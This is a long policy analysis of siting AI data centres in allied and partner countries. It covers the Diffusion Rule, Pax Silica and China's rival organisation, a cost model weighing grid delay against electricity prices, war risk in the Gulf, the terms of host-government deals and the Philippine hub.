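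War is a real danger, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed. A campus of this size would be hard to back up, although supporters can answer that no site is perfectly safe and that customer inference can move elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on the Gulf states, which seems right, but their advice needs a numerical limit. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit is a reasonable starting point. A company that kept to it could lose every site in the UAE and still have at least 93% of its compute.

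The Gulf governments want these deals because they expect oil income to decline and want an industry to replace it. They would also like some of the compute for their own companies and languages. They do not want to break with China, which buys much of their oil. Individual negotiation is better for them than a list because they can offer money and energy in place of an alliance, but it is less secure because another US president could reopen the deal.

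### China's offer

China is forming its own international AI group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping launched it a year later in Shanghai, its planned headquarters. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Chinese officials present the organization as a way for countries to work together on innovation. An accompanying government plan covers eight areas, including computing infrastructure, open technology and security.

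The offer appeals to countries that feel left out. Before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. China can also offer cheap models that anyone may download and run. It is less clear how much hardware it can supply, because its own companies are short of advanced chips.

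In August, Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups. It has critical minerals that both powers want, and it lies between China and Russia, so it can't easily turn away from either neighbour. Stanciuc suggests that the American letter could make its position untenable. Kazakhstan was still on the reported list of Pax Silica members in November. The group would lose a mineral supplier if it expelled Kazakhstan, but letting it stay would show other countries that the warning was negotiable.

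Beijing objects to exclusive blocs. The day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed circles, 金融界 reports. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive American companies of their markets.

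Much of the economic argument is sound, but friendshoring is meant partly to reduce the danger posed by China's own limits on mineral exports. American officials are just as blunt about the contest, with Helberg saying at the Hudson Institute that opponents were using dependency "as a leash". A smaller country faces a similar risk if it depends on either side, and pressure to choose one makes that risk harder to spread.

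### Five countries, judged three ways

The table applies the three methods to five possible host countries. It covers their political standing with the US government but not the cost of building in each.

| Country | Diffusion Rule | Pax Silica | Separate deal with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Favoured, no cap | Founder; signed in San Francisco | Technology agreement, September 2025 |
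| Poland | Capped | Only through the EU | No large compute deal |
| Singapore | Capped | Founder; signed in San Francisco | No large compute deal |
| India | Capped | Joined February 2026; signed in San Francisco | Trade statement promising more sales of AI chips, February 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Capped | Joined January 2026; signed in San Francisco | Data centre agreement, May 2025 |

The United Kingdom does well by every method. It shares intelligence with the United States and has strong export controls. Despite this trust between their security services, Washington put the 2025 technology agreement on hold within three months because of a trade dispute over tariffs and food standards.

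Poland gets the strangest result. It is a NATO member that hosts about 10,000 American troops, yet it was in the same tier as the UAE on the legal list. It is the only one of the five that has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration individually. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced in June that the Commission had signed on behalf of the EU, but this ties Poland only weakly to the declaration because the Polish government, not the EU, runs Poland's security policy. Poland has no major role in making chips, which may explain why the signatories to a supply-chain agreement had less interest in it. It also borders Ukraine, Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so the risk of attack would count against it on any method that considered geography.

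Singapore is a useful partner, but it has too little land and spare electricity to host much compute, even if it qualified under every method. Its major port, chip factories and capable government made it a natural founder of Pax Silica. Its trade also makes chip diversion easier. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, which shows that the problem exists and that the authorities act on it.

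India buys Russian weapons and avoids formal alliances, which helps to explain why it is outside the favoured group. Its treatment depends on how Washington weighs that record against India's huge number of AI users, its many engineers and its own rivalry with China. A club can admit such a country without requiring it to become an ally. The February 2026 trade statement went further by promising more trade in graphics processors, though it set no quantity.

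The UAE's ranking changes most between methods. On the legal list it had the same small cap as countries with no AI industry, but its money and energy brought it one of the largest deals. In the four months between the rule and the deal, the American government changed, and the new one gave more weight to what a host could build than to how closely it was allied. The UAE's system of government and its distance from Iran stayed the same over that period.

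None of the methods accounts for the work a site would do, so policymakers should decide that first. Frontier training needs a host that meets the requirements for security, politics and physical safety, and of these five countries only the United Kingdom comes close. Poland would be a reasonable place to serve European customers, and Singapore to serve a modest amount of Asian demand, provided that inspectors could check the sites. India suits inference for its own enormous market, starting with older models. The UAE could run inference for the Gulf and nearby regions, with spare capacity kept out of reach of Iranian drones and a limit on each company's share.

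## Working out what a site costs, including delay

A country can pass every political test and still be a poor place to build a data centre if the site would open too late or cost too much to run. The most detailed public comparison of these costs is a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues published in June 2026 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They found that time to power, the time from a project's approval until its first chips are running, affects a site's value more than electricity prices, taxes or tariffs do. Simple arithmetic reproduces most of this finding, but the finding depends heavily on how much companies will pay to rent chips.

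### How the Carnegie model works

The model covers the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries. Two are in North America (the United States and Canada), four in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Finland) and four elsewhere (the UAE, India, South Korea and Australia). A hyperscaler builds it on an empty site, pays for it out of profits and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The calculation has five steps:

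1. Add up the capital costs: chips and other IT equipment, the building, cooling and electrical systems, and any generators on the site. Only the costs other than IT equipment vary by country.
2. Estimate the revenue. Each chip rents for $10 an hour at first and is busy 70% of the time, so the site earns nearly $200 million a month when it reaches full capacity. Rents then fall as newer chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.
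3. Subtract electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes.
4. Date each year's cash flow, allowing for the country's time to power and another 12 months to reach full capacity.
5. Convert twelve years of cash flows into today's money, and add a terminal value for what the site is worth afterwards.

The result is the life cycle value:

value = C₁ ÷ 1.06 + C₂ ÷ 1.06² + … + (Cₙ + T) ÷ 1.06ⁿ

Here C is a year's income minus that year's costs, n is the last year of operation and T is the terminal value. The 1.06 comes from a discount rate of 6% a year after inflation, roughly what large technology companies pay for capital.

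The terminal value is eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Twelve years of discounting at 6% cuts it in half. If those earnings averaged $1 billion, the terminal value would add about $4 billion to the total. This estimate is generous because earnings before depreciation leave out the cost of buying new chips every four years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the total is sensitive to this step.

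Each country's value is the average of two calculations. In one, the site waits for a grid connection. In the other, it starts on behind-the-meter power, meaning electricity from its own gas turbines or engines, and moves to the grid later.

### What a year's delay costs

The site in the United States is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various setbacks would destroy.

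| Change to the US site | Lost value | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million | 5.5% |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 4.4% |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million | 3.4% |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million | 1.7% |
| Price of gas turbines doubles (on-site power only) | $168 million | 1.7% |
| Hot climate needs more cooling | $60 million | 0.6% |

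Electricity matters less than public debate suggests. At the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for the US grid, a site drawing 100 MW all year spends about $66 million on electricity and earns around $2.4 billion in its first full year. They conclude that a company should be willing to pay at least double the US price for power if that lets it open a year sooner.

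The tariff in the table is 20% on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it. American data centres are exempt from the current chip tariff, so this is a possible future cost.

Delay is expensive mainly because it postpones revenue. Money already spent on land and construction also earns nothing in the meantime, and owners who borrowed still have to pay interest. A company that develops its own models may lose more than the table shows, because the revenue estimate includes only what the chips would rent for, not the harm of falling behind rivals in research.

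### Why most costs differ so little between countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America's estimate that IT equipment makes up about 80% of an AI data centre's capital cost. Nvidia charges similar prices everywhere, so countries compete only on the remaining 20%. If construction were 25% cheaper in one country, the whole site would be 5% cheaper. Land is about 1% of the total.

Other estimates of the equipment share are lower. The model itself uses about 70%. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) prices one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks at about $3 million, which is 67% of the $4.5 million total for the rack and the data centre built around it. If equipment is 70% of the total, cutting construction costs by 25% would save 7.5% overall. Either way, a subsidy for buildings has to be very large to change where companies build.

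*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that siting data centres wherever in the world conditions are best could cut construction costs by 44–47%. The costs it lists are for the building, cooling, electrical systems and contractors, not chips. If those items are a fifth of the total cost including chips, the saving is about 9% of that total.

The UAE comes first in the Carnegie ranking, with a site worth 3.5% more than the American one. The United States is second, Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany is last. India builds cheaply but slowly. (The ranking leaves out its new tax holiday for foreign operators, which could lift it above the United States.)

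An independent comparison also suggests that the UAE's advantage isn't low cost. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that building and running a 100 MW site costs about the same there as in the United States, where energy is cheaper but buildings cost more. GovAI calls its estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a site of that size in the UAE. The paper doesn't model the time needed to connect to the grid.

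### Working the sum by hand

Suppose a delay moves every cost and every payment in a project back by t years without changing any of the amounts. The project's value is then multiplied by:

1 ÷ 1.06^t

For a one-year delay this is 0.943, a loss of 5.7%. The full model gives 5.5%, so almost all of the cost of delay comes from the discount rate.

The same calculation can be used for a quick comparison of countries. The times below are the Carnegie estimates, and the last two columns show how a site's value would change if it differed from the American site only in its opening date.

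| Country | Time to power | Change in value at 6% | Change in value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | +1.0% | +1.6% |
| United States | 24 months | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | −4.7% | −7.6% |
| South Korea | 40 months | −7.5% | −11.9% |
| Germany | 42 months | −8.4% | −13.3% |

A two-month lead explains only about one percentage point of the UAE's 3.5% advantage, so the rest must come from other inputs, such as taxes, or from the way the model handles dates.

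The 10% column suits a smaller company that borrows at higher rates. A year's delay costs such a company 9.1% of the project's value, though the project is worth less to begin with. Smaller cloud companies therefore have even more reason than Google or Microsoft to avoid countries where projects take longer.

These calculations assume that the owner can postpone buying the chips. That is often true, since chips usually arrive at the end of construction. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect more companies to sign contracts with fixed delivery dates, so chips could sit in a warehouse until the site has power.

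At Colossus 2's cost of roughly $38 million per MW, a 100 MW site would cost $3.8 billion, including about $3 billion of IT equipment. At a 6% discount rate, paying for the equipment a year before it can run adds $170 million to the cost of the delay, bringing it to about $740 million. If the chips also lose one of their four useful years while they wait, that wastes another $750 million. This raises the total to about $1.5 billion, or 15% of the site's value. At a 10% discount rate, the total is about $1.9 billion.

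Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, valued each hour that an Nvidia H100 stands idle at its market rent of $2.40. At that price, 100,000 idle chips cost $2.1 billion a year. A site of that size needs about 131 MW, so a year's delay costs $1.6 billion per 100 MW. This is three times the Carnegie figure because Newkirk and colleagues treat the year's revenue as lost, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat it as postponed. The higher figure is the right one for a company that has already bought the chips, and the lower one for a company that hasn't.

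### Why projects wait

Most large projects have to wait for a grid connection. In the United States in 2024, new power plants above 20 MW waited a median of 30 months for approval of their connection requests, and another 35 months before they were running. In South Korea, a major transmission line from the east coast to the capital region is eight years late. Qu and colleagues cite waits of five to seven years for data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, and more than a decade in the United Kingdom.

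The UK figure is far above the 34 months in the table because the 34 months is a Carnegie estimate that averages grid projects with ones that start on their own power, and assumes a favourable location. A grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in the UK.

Shortages of equipment lengthen these queues. Delivery of a large transformer took about a year before the pandemic and can now take up to five years, because manufacturers build each one to order and skilled workers are scarce. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that gas turbines and the transformers that connect them to the grid take three to four years, up from about 18 months. It also describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later say they can't deliver it until 2029, often without paying a penalty.

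Permits can be fast or extremely slow. Texas took 11 days in January 2025 to approve ten gas turbines for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene. The American company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100 MW site. The Carnegie times leave out early planning and land permits, so they probably understate the delay in countries where those steps are slow.

Governments can shorten the wait for a grid connection. Texas connects new power plants before it has finished strengthening the grid around them, and tells them to cut output when lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the United States. Britain adopted a similar rule in 2010 and cut the average wait by five years, but it pays generators when it tells them to stop, which costs consumers at least £1 billion a year.

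Qu and colleagues expect 10–15% of the world's data centres to be waiting for a grid connection in 2030 if countries rely on expanding their own grids. They calculate that building in places with spare energy, preferably Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, could bring more than 95% of this delayed capacity into service. This supports friendshoring, since most of those countries are American allies or partners. But the result comes from a computer search for the best sites, and companies have fewer choices once they account for politics, customers and security.

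### What on-site gas saves and costs

Behind-the-meter power lets a site open before its grid connection is ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project takes 18 months to start up if it uses its own gas generators and 30 months if it uses the grid. Opening a year earlier is worth about $550 million for a 100 MW site.

A generating plant for a site with no grid connection costs about $5 billion per GW of computing capacity, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). That is roughly $500 million for 100 MW, or nearly all the money the site would gain by opening earlier. The plant still pays off if the owner can keep it as backup or sell it once the site has a grid connection. The Carnegie model seems to be based on much cheaper generators, since doubling the price of turbines adds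 only $168 million to the site's cost. A temporary plant needs less spare capacity than a permanent one, which may explain part of the difference.

The electricity is more expensive too, especially at small sites. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that power from a 10–20 MW gas plant costs 25–30 cents per kilowatt-hour, three or four times the Carnegie price for grid electricity. Larger plants cost much less to run per unit of power.

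Developers can hold costs down by accepting more outages. Data centres used to aim for power 99.999% of the time, which on-site plants can provide only with a lot of spare equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI sites aim for 99% and have no backup generators. Newkirk and colleagues found that 99% was worth paying for almost everywhere they tested, but that 99.9% wasn't worth the extra cost in any location.

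The two groups disagree about how quickly gas power can be built. Newkirk and colleagues allow four years for a gas plant because of the shortage of turbines. Holbrook and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, many of them selling smaller piston engines. Newkirk and colleagues did not model those engines, so their estimate is probably too long for a developer willing to use hundreds of them. OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have more than 500 such engines.

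Equipment orders are a poor guide to what will open on time. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of American data centre capacity by the end of 2026, compared with 75 GW of firm equipment orders. Projects have been late because of air permits, gas pipelines, worker shortages, and lenders who want a customer to sign first.

Gas plants also emit carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which can lead to legal challenges. Mississippi let the turbines that power Colossus 2 run for up to a year without an air permit by classing them as temporary, and opponents are challenging the decision in federal court. A host with stricter air-quality rules could not do the same.

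Solar panels with batteries are another option for sunny countries. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that such a system takes 24 months to build. The system was rarely the cheapest source of electricity, but it had the lowest total cost in 85% of the American locations they tested once they counted the value of opening early. That share fell to about 55% if gas plants took three years instead of four. Their preferred design uses direct current throughout, which avoids losses but needs some equipment that manufacturers don't yet sell in quantity. It also takes up hundreds or thousands of acres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Australia and Spain as allies with enough sun for this.

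### War in the Gulf and the price of insurance

The ranking puts the UAE first but excludes the effects of the war in which Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added two scenarios to show what those effects might be.

| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding IT equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
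| War insurance, yearly share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with the US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE drops to sixth place. A year's delay accounts for about half of the fall by the hand calculation, and insurance and more expensive construction account for the rest. Shipping in the region was still risky in July 2026, when S&P Global reported war-risk insurance premiums for ships passing through the Red Sea's southern strait.

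The insurance figures in the scenarios are well below the prices brokers reported. *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said $100 million of cover had cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million in early April, or 5% of the insured amount. At that rate, full cover for a $3.8 billion site would cost $190 million a year, compared with $38 million in the prolonged war scenario.

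However, nobody could have bought full cover at any price, because the most that insurers would offer for one property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million. An owner who bought that maximum would pay $5 million a year, less than in either scenario, and would bear the risk on the other $3.7 billion. The scenarios' premium therefore makes more sense as money set aside for uninsured damage. Setting aside 1% of the site's cost each year is enough if the yearly chance of losing the whole site is one in a hundred. That chance looks too low for a prolonged war, given that Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi. Premiums may have fallen since April, so a developer would need a new quote.

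### How far to trust the model

The estimates of time to power are partly guesswork. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 large projects tracked by Epoch AI, which dates them from satellite images and permits. On average, sites with their own power took 13 months to open, and grid-connected sites took 25. The researchers then added five months to each figure because queues are getting longer and these projects may be unusually fast. The extra five months reduce a site's value by about 2.4%, which is most of the gap between the United States and the UAE.

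They had far fewer examples outside the United States. The estimate for India's grid relies mainly on two projects, and the one for the UAE largely on a single site that had not yet opened. They describe their confidence in the figures for countries other than the United States as moderate to low. Errors of a few months would not close the 18-month gap between the United States and Germany, but they could change the order of the countries near the top.

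The model also counts cash flows by the year, which distorts the cost of delays shorter than a year. The hand calculation is a better guide for these. It gives a cost of $290 million for a six-month delay, while the model gives $353 million, about 65% of the cost of a full year's delay. In the model, an extra month of delay sometimes raises the site's value, because it pushes a large payment for chips into the next year.

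Using Carnegie's 6% rate in every country is a further simplification. Qu and colleagues vary the cost of capital with the risk of investing in each place, and exclude the riskiest regions altogether. If investors wanted 8% to build in a riskier country, they would value income ten years away 17% less than at 6%, which is twice the reduction for Germany's delays.

Revenue matters more than any of these. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips earn the same everywhere, but a 5% rise in revenue increases a site's value by 8.5%. They found that Amazon's and Google's prices for an older generation of chips were within a 10% band in most countries, but 23% higher in South Korea. If a Korean site could charge that much more for its whole life, its value would rise by about 39%, far more than the 7.5% it loses by opening late. The premium would probably shrink as more data centres opened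 there, and it applies only to inference. Even so, a country where sites open late but customers pay more may be a better location than the ranking suggests.

The level of rents is just as uncertain. The model's first full year of revenue works out to about $24 billion per GW. OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* quotes a December 2025 SemiAnalysis estimate of $10–12 billion. By August 2026, SemiAnalysis reported prices of up to $50 billion for large amounts of capacity available soon. At the Carnegie price, a rack earns about $4.4 million a year, almost as much as the $4.5 million it costs to build. Returns that high attract competitors, so rents could fall faster than they have in the past.

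If revenue fell by about 12% and stayed there, the American site's value would drop to $8 billion. A year's delay would then cost $440 million, the same as doubling the electricity price, and if revenue fell any further, electricity would matter more than delay. Host governments can't control the world price of computing, so a country that offers only quick approval is relying on chips staying scarce. Canada and Finland, which have cheap power as well as fairly short waits, would be safer choices if the market weakened.

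## Agreeing terms with the host government

A developer needs terms that last as long as it expects to earn money in the host country, which is at least twelve years in the Carnegie model. Several kinds of document set those terms. Governments sign framework statements, most of them non-binding. The US Commerce Department issues export licences, which bind the companies that ship and receive the chips. Companies sign contracts for land, power and computing, and the host country passes laws on tax and data. Press releases tend to mix signed commitments with hopes, so the table separates them for four projects.

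| Project | Signed or licensed | Only announced or proposed | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI campus, Abu Dhabi | Government framework, May 2025; US export licences since then | 5 GW in total | Two buildings for the first 200 MW complete, December 2026 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Government AI partnership and a licence for up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, November 2025 | 6 GW by 2034, including a 500 MW site for Elon Musk's xAI | $3 billion investment in xAI, February 2026 |
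| Stargate UK | Non-binding technology memorandum between the governments, September 2025 | Up to 31,000 Nvidia chips for OpenAI | OpenAI paused the project, April 2026 |
| Pax Silica hub, Philippines | Pax Silica Declaration, April 2026 | A 4,000-acre industrial zone | No agreement on the hub; officials want a framework by the end of 2026 |

The gap between the first two columns is large. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports completed buildings in Abu Dhabi with room for 4% of the planned 5 GW. Humain's 35,000 licensed chips would need roughly 70 MW, about 1% of its 2034 target.

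### Who owns and operates the site

In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 builds the campus and several American companies help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster on which G42 works with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

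In July 2026 the United States asked for more. It let G42 buy the most advanced chips without limit, on condition that the company "become American" within nine months (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*), or by about April 2027. If the condition means moving G42's headquarters or ownership, the UAE's leading AI company would be subject to American law wherever it operated.

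Saudi Arabia has kept more control. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which plans to run data centres and rent them to foreign tenants, so Humain would also bear the loss if the tenants left. Under the Stargate UK plan, a British company, Nscale, would run the site and OpenAI would be its customer. OpenAI had promised only to "explore" taking the chips, so it could pause without breaking a contract. It blamed the pause on energy costs and regulation.

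### Dividing the capacity and the investment

The Commerce Department's announcement reserves the Abu Dhabi campus for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. A draft that Reuters reported at the time would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Emirati users can also rent computing capacity from the American companies, but as ordinary customers they have no guaranteed amount.

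A host that wants a guarantee should ask for a share of working capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, rather than a fixed number of chips. Owners replace chips about every four years, so a fixed number would soon be a small part of the site's capacity. The clause also has to specify who gets priority when demand exceeds supply.

In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. American officials said in 2025 that the UAE would fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, 5 GW in the UAE would cost $150 billion, and matching it in the United States would cost about the same again, though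 partners could fund part of it.

These investments also discourage either side from breaking the deal, because the United States could use its courts or sanctions to seize or freeze Emirati assets there, and the Emirati authorities could seize American chips in Abu Dhabi. More Gulf money may follow. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds have discussed joining a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI.

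Hosts contribute electricity too. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). An agreement should specify who pays for the new power plants and lines, because otherwise households may pay for them through their bills.

### Security duties and continued supply

Hosts have made fairly specific promises about security. The UAE promised to prevent chips from being diverted and to strengthen checks on who uses them. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding security agreement, with assurances to both governments. Humain had to accept security and reporting conditions for its 2025 licence.

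American promises of supply are weaker. Members of Pax Silica say only that they will "endeavor" to give each other access to technology, which has guaranteed Singapore little. Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the United States published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries with a higher risk of diversion. The rule exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if they meet reporting requirements. A Singaporean operator therefore needs a licence that an American competitor in Singapore can avoid.

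In July, the UAE became the first Arab country with A:5 status, which BIS gives to the countries it trusts most (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). The change opens the way for the Emirati government to buy AI chips without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in return. Washington would have kept more bargaining power by making the concession in stages, as each security measure passed inspection.

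Legal status is worth more to a host than a diplomatic promise, but the Commerce Department can rewrite its own regulations quickly. A stronger supply clause would specify quantities and dates, cover spare parts and software updates for the working life of the chips, and require several months' notice before any suspension.

### Breach and exit

The United States has many ways to punish a breach. In the November rule, BIS lists measures it may take against countries that tolerate evasion, including limits on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status. It can also blacklist the companies involved. The host government has cruder options, such as cutting the power or seizing the building, but using them would scare off other investors.

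Some disputes will have nothing to do with AI. The British memorandum was to take effect alongside progress on a separate trade deal, which made it easy for Washington to suspend the memorandum during the trade dispute. A host should try to keep its AI agreement separate from trade negotiations and have an arbitrator in a third country settle disputes. The exit terms should cover who removes the chips, how the operator proves it has deleted model weights and customer data, and how long local users have to move their work.

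"Data embassies" could settle which country's courts have authority over the data. Estonia has kept copies of government records in Luxembourg since 2018, under a treaty that protects the site much like an embassy. Saudi Arabia proposed a law in 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies store data in the country under foreign law. This would reassure customers, but the host would give up some of the authority over data that local data centres are supposed to give it.

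### The Philippine hub

The Pax Silica hub in the Philippines is an example of a government announcing a project before settling its terms. The hub is planned for New Clark City, north of Manila, and would cover chips, AI and critical minerals. The state's Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA) sent Washington a proposal in April, but it describes only a coordination office. The proposal leaves the exact boundaries and the rent from the third year onwards to be settled later, according to EconoTimes' *Manila Protesters Challenge U.S.-Led Pax Silica Plan Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

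In August, officials told a Senate hearing that investors had not submitted a development plan for the US-Philippines AI hub and that consultations with local communities were incomplete (Newsbytes.PH, *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation*, 2026). This makes the investment and jobs forecasts hard to believe. The government expects up to $70 billion of investment, while an official cited in *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease* (Constantin, 2026) suggested $10 billion. Estimates of new jobs range from 130,000 to 200,000.

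The lease is the most sensitive term. BCDA says that the land will stay under Philippine ownership and jurisdiction and that investors will only rent it. But Constantin also reports that officials were considering a 99-year lease to the US government, which would be a very different tenant from a chip company.

President Trump visited Manila in November without signing a deal for the hub. President Marcos had said it was not on the agenda (Smith, 2026, *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*). The White House did announce a separate cloud partnership, which includes a plan to modernise the Philippine defence cloud.

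Protesters object to the hub on several grounds, which Le (2026), in *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project*, describes:

- **Land:** the Indigenous Aeta people have an unresolved claim to ancestral land in the area, and some say that BCDA is pressing them to leave. BCDA says the site is public land and that it will displace no Indigenous communities.
- **Water and power:** the finished hub would use 65–90 million litres of water a day and up to 3 GW of electricity. BCDA plans to recycle surplus water and has arranged 500 MW of solar power, a sixth of the maximum demand and available only by day.
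- **Sovereignty:** opponents fear that the project will drag the country into the rivalry between the United States and China.

Critics also doubt that the Philippines would gain much industry of its own. Geronimo (2026), in *Pax Silica may bring billions, but not Filipino industries, IBON says*, reports that the Philippine research group IBON Foundation expects more foreign-owned factories but no Filipino-owned industrial sector. *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026), a policy brief, predicts that foreign companies and well-connected local businesses will take much of the value. The government responds that the Philippines already exports many chips but does mostly low-value assembly and testing, and that the hub would bring better-paid stages of production. Smith adds that Chinese pressure in the South China Sea gives Manila good reason to work with Washington.

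Human Rights Watch counted at least 245 arrests around the November protests. Opponents have asked the government to publish a draft of the agreement, which Smith calls a reasonable place to start. Investors should want this too, because a deal that the president signs without public support may not last. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept American military bases in the country.

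### What local compute brings, and who controls it

Host governments want more from data centres than rent. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Local sites also let a government process records that can't legally leave the country, and give its engineers a chance to learn.

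None of this makes a country independent. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and models, and so get to define sovereignty themselves. It compares these sales with the concessions through which American and British oil companies controlled land in the Middle East in the 20th century.

The comparison has limits, as Yew and colleagues accept, because oil companies came for a resource that was already in the ground, while AI companies offer to supply one. Today's hosts are therefore in a weaker position. A government that nationalised an oil field kept the oil, but one that seized a data centre would need the United States to sell it new chips as the old ones became outdated within a few years.

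The best evidence on who runs foreign data centres is still Richardson and colleagues' dataset of 775 projects, worth $360 billion in total. They searched 193 countries, starting with an AI search tool and then checking every entry by hand, and found projects in 123. They recorded each operator's nationality and used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity, since few owners publish chip counts.

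| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country (excluding China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

These shares are very uncertain because some operators are unknown. If all the unknown operators were American, the American share of investment would be 84%. If all were local, the local share would be 47%, almost equal to the American share. The total also includes planned projects, some of which will never open, and the data predate the Gulf deals.

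Richardson and colleagues combine their 48% figure with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. On these numbers, the American government could claim some legal authority over 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The host government has a claim too, but if it relies on an American operator, it can't assume that its orders will prevail. Using a local operator solves only part of the problem, since every AI project in the dataset with known GPUs used American designs.

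### The fear of being cut off

The US government could interrupt a host's compute in several ways. An order to an American cloud company could stop its service there within hours. A ban on software updates and spare parts would leave a locally owned data centre running, but it would become less secure and less reliable each month. A ban on new chips would take years to have its full effect.

The danger began to seem real to Europeans in 2025, when the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never cut off its services to the court. A month later, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

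One European response is to use local operators. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, a cloud provider that runs Google's technology. S3NS has a French security certificate that limits foreign ownership and requires protection from non-European laws. This makes American data requests or service orders harder to enforce, but S3NS still depends on Google for updates.

The European Union also plans up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and has announced a €20 billion fund for them. In January 2026 it changed its law to let EU money pay for up to 17% of a site's computing infrastructure. National governments are to contribute at least as much, and private investors are to cover the rest. No gigafactory had opened by late 2026. If all five used chips as powerful as Nvidia's GB200, they would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more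 than Colossus 2 had in September. That would be enough for Europe to keep essential public services running in a dispute, but not to match the American companies.

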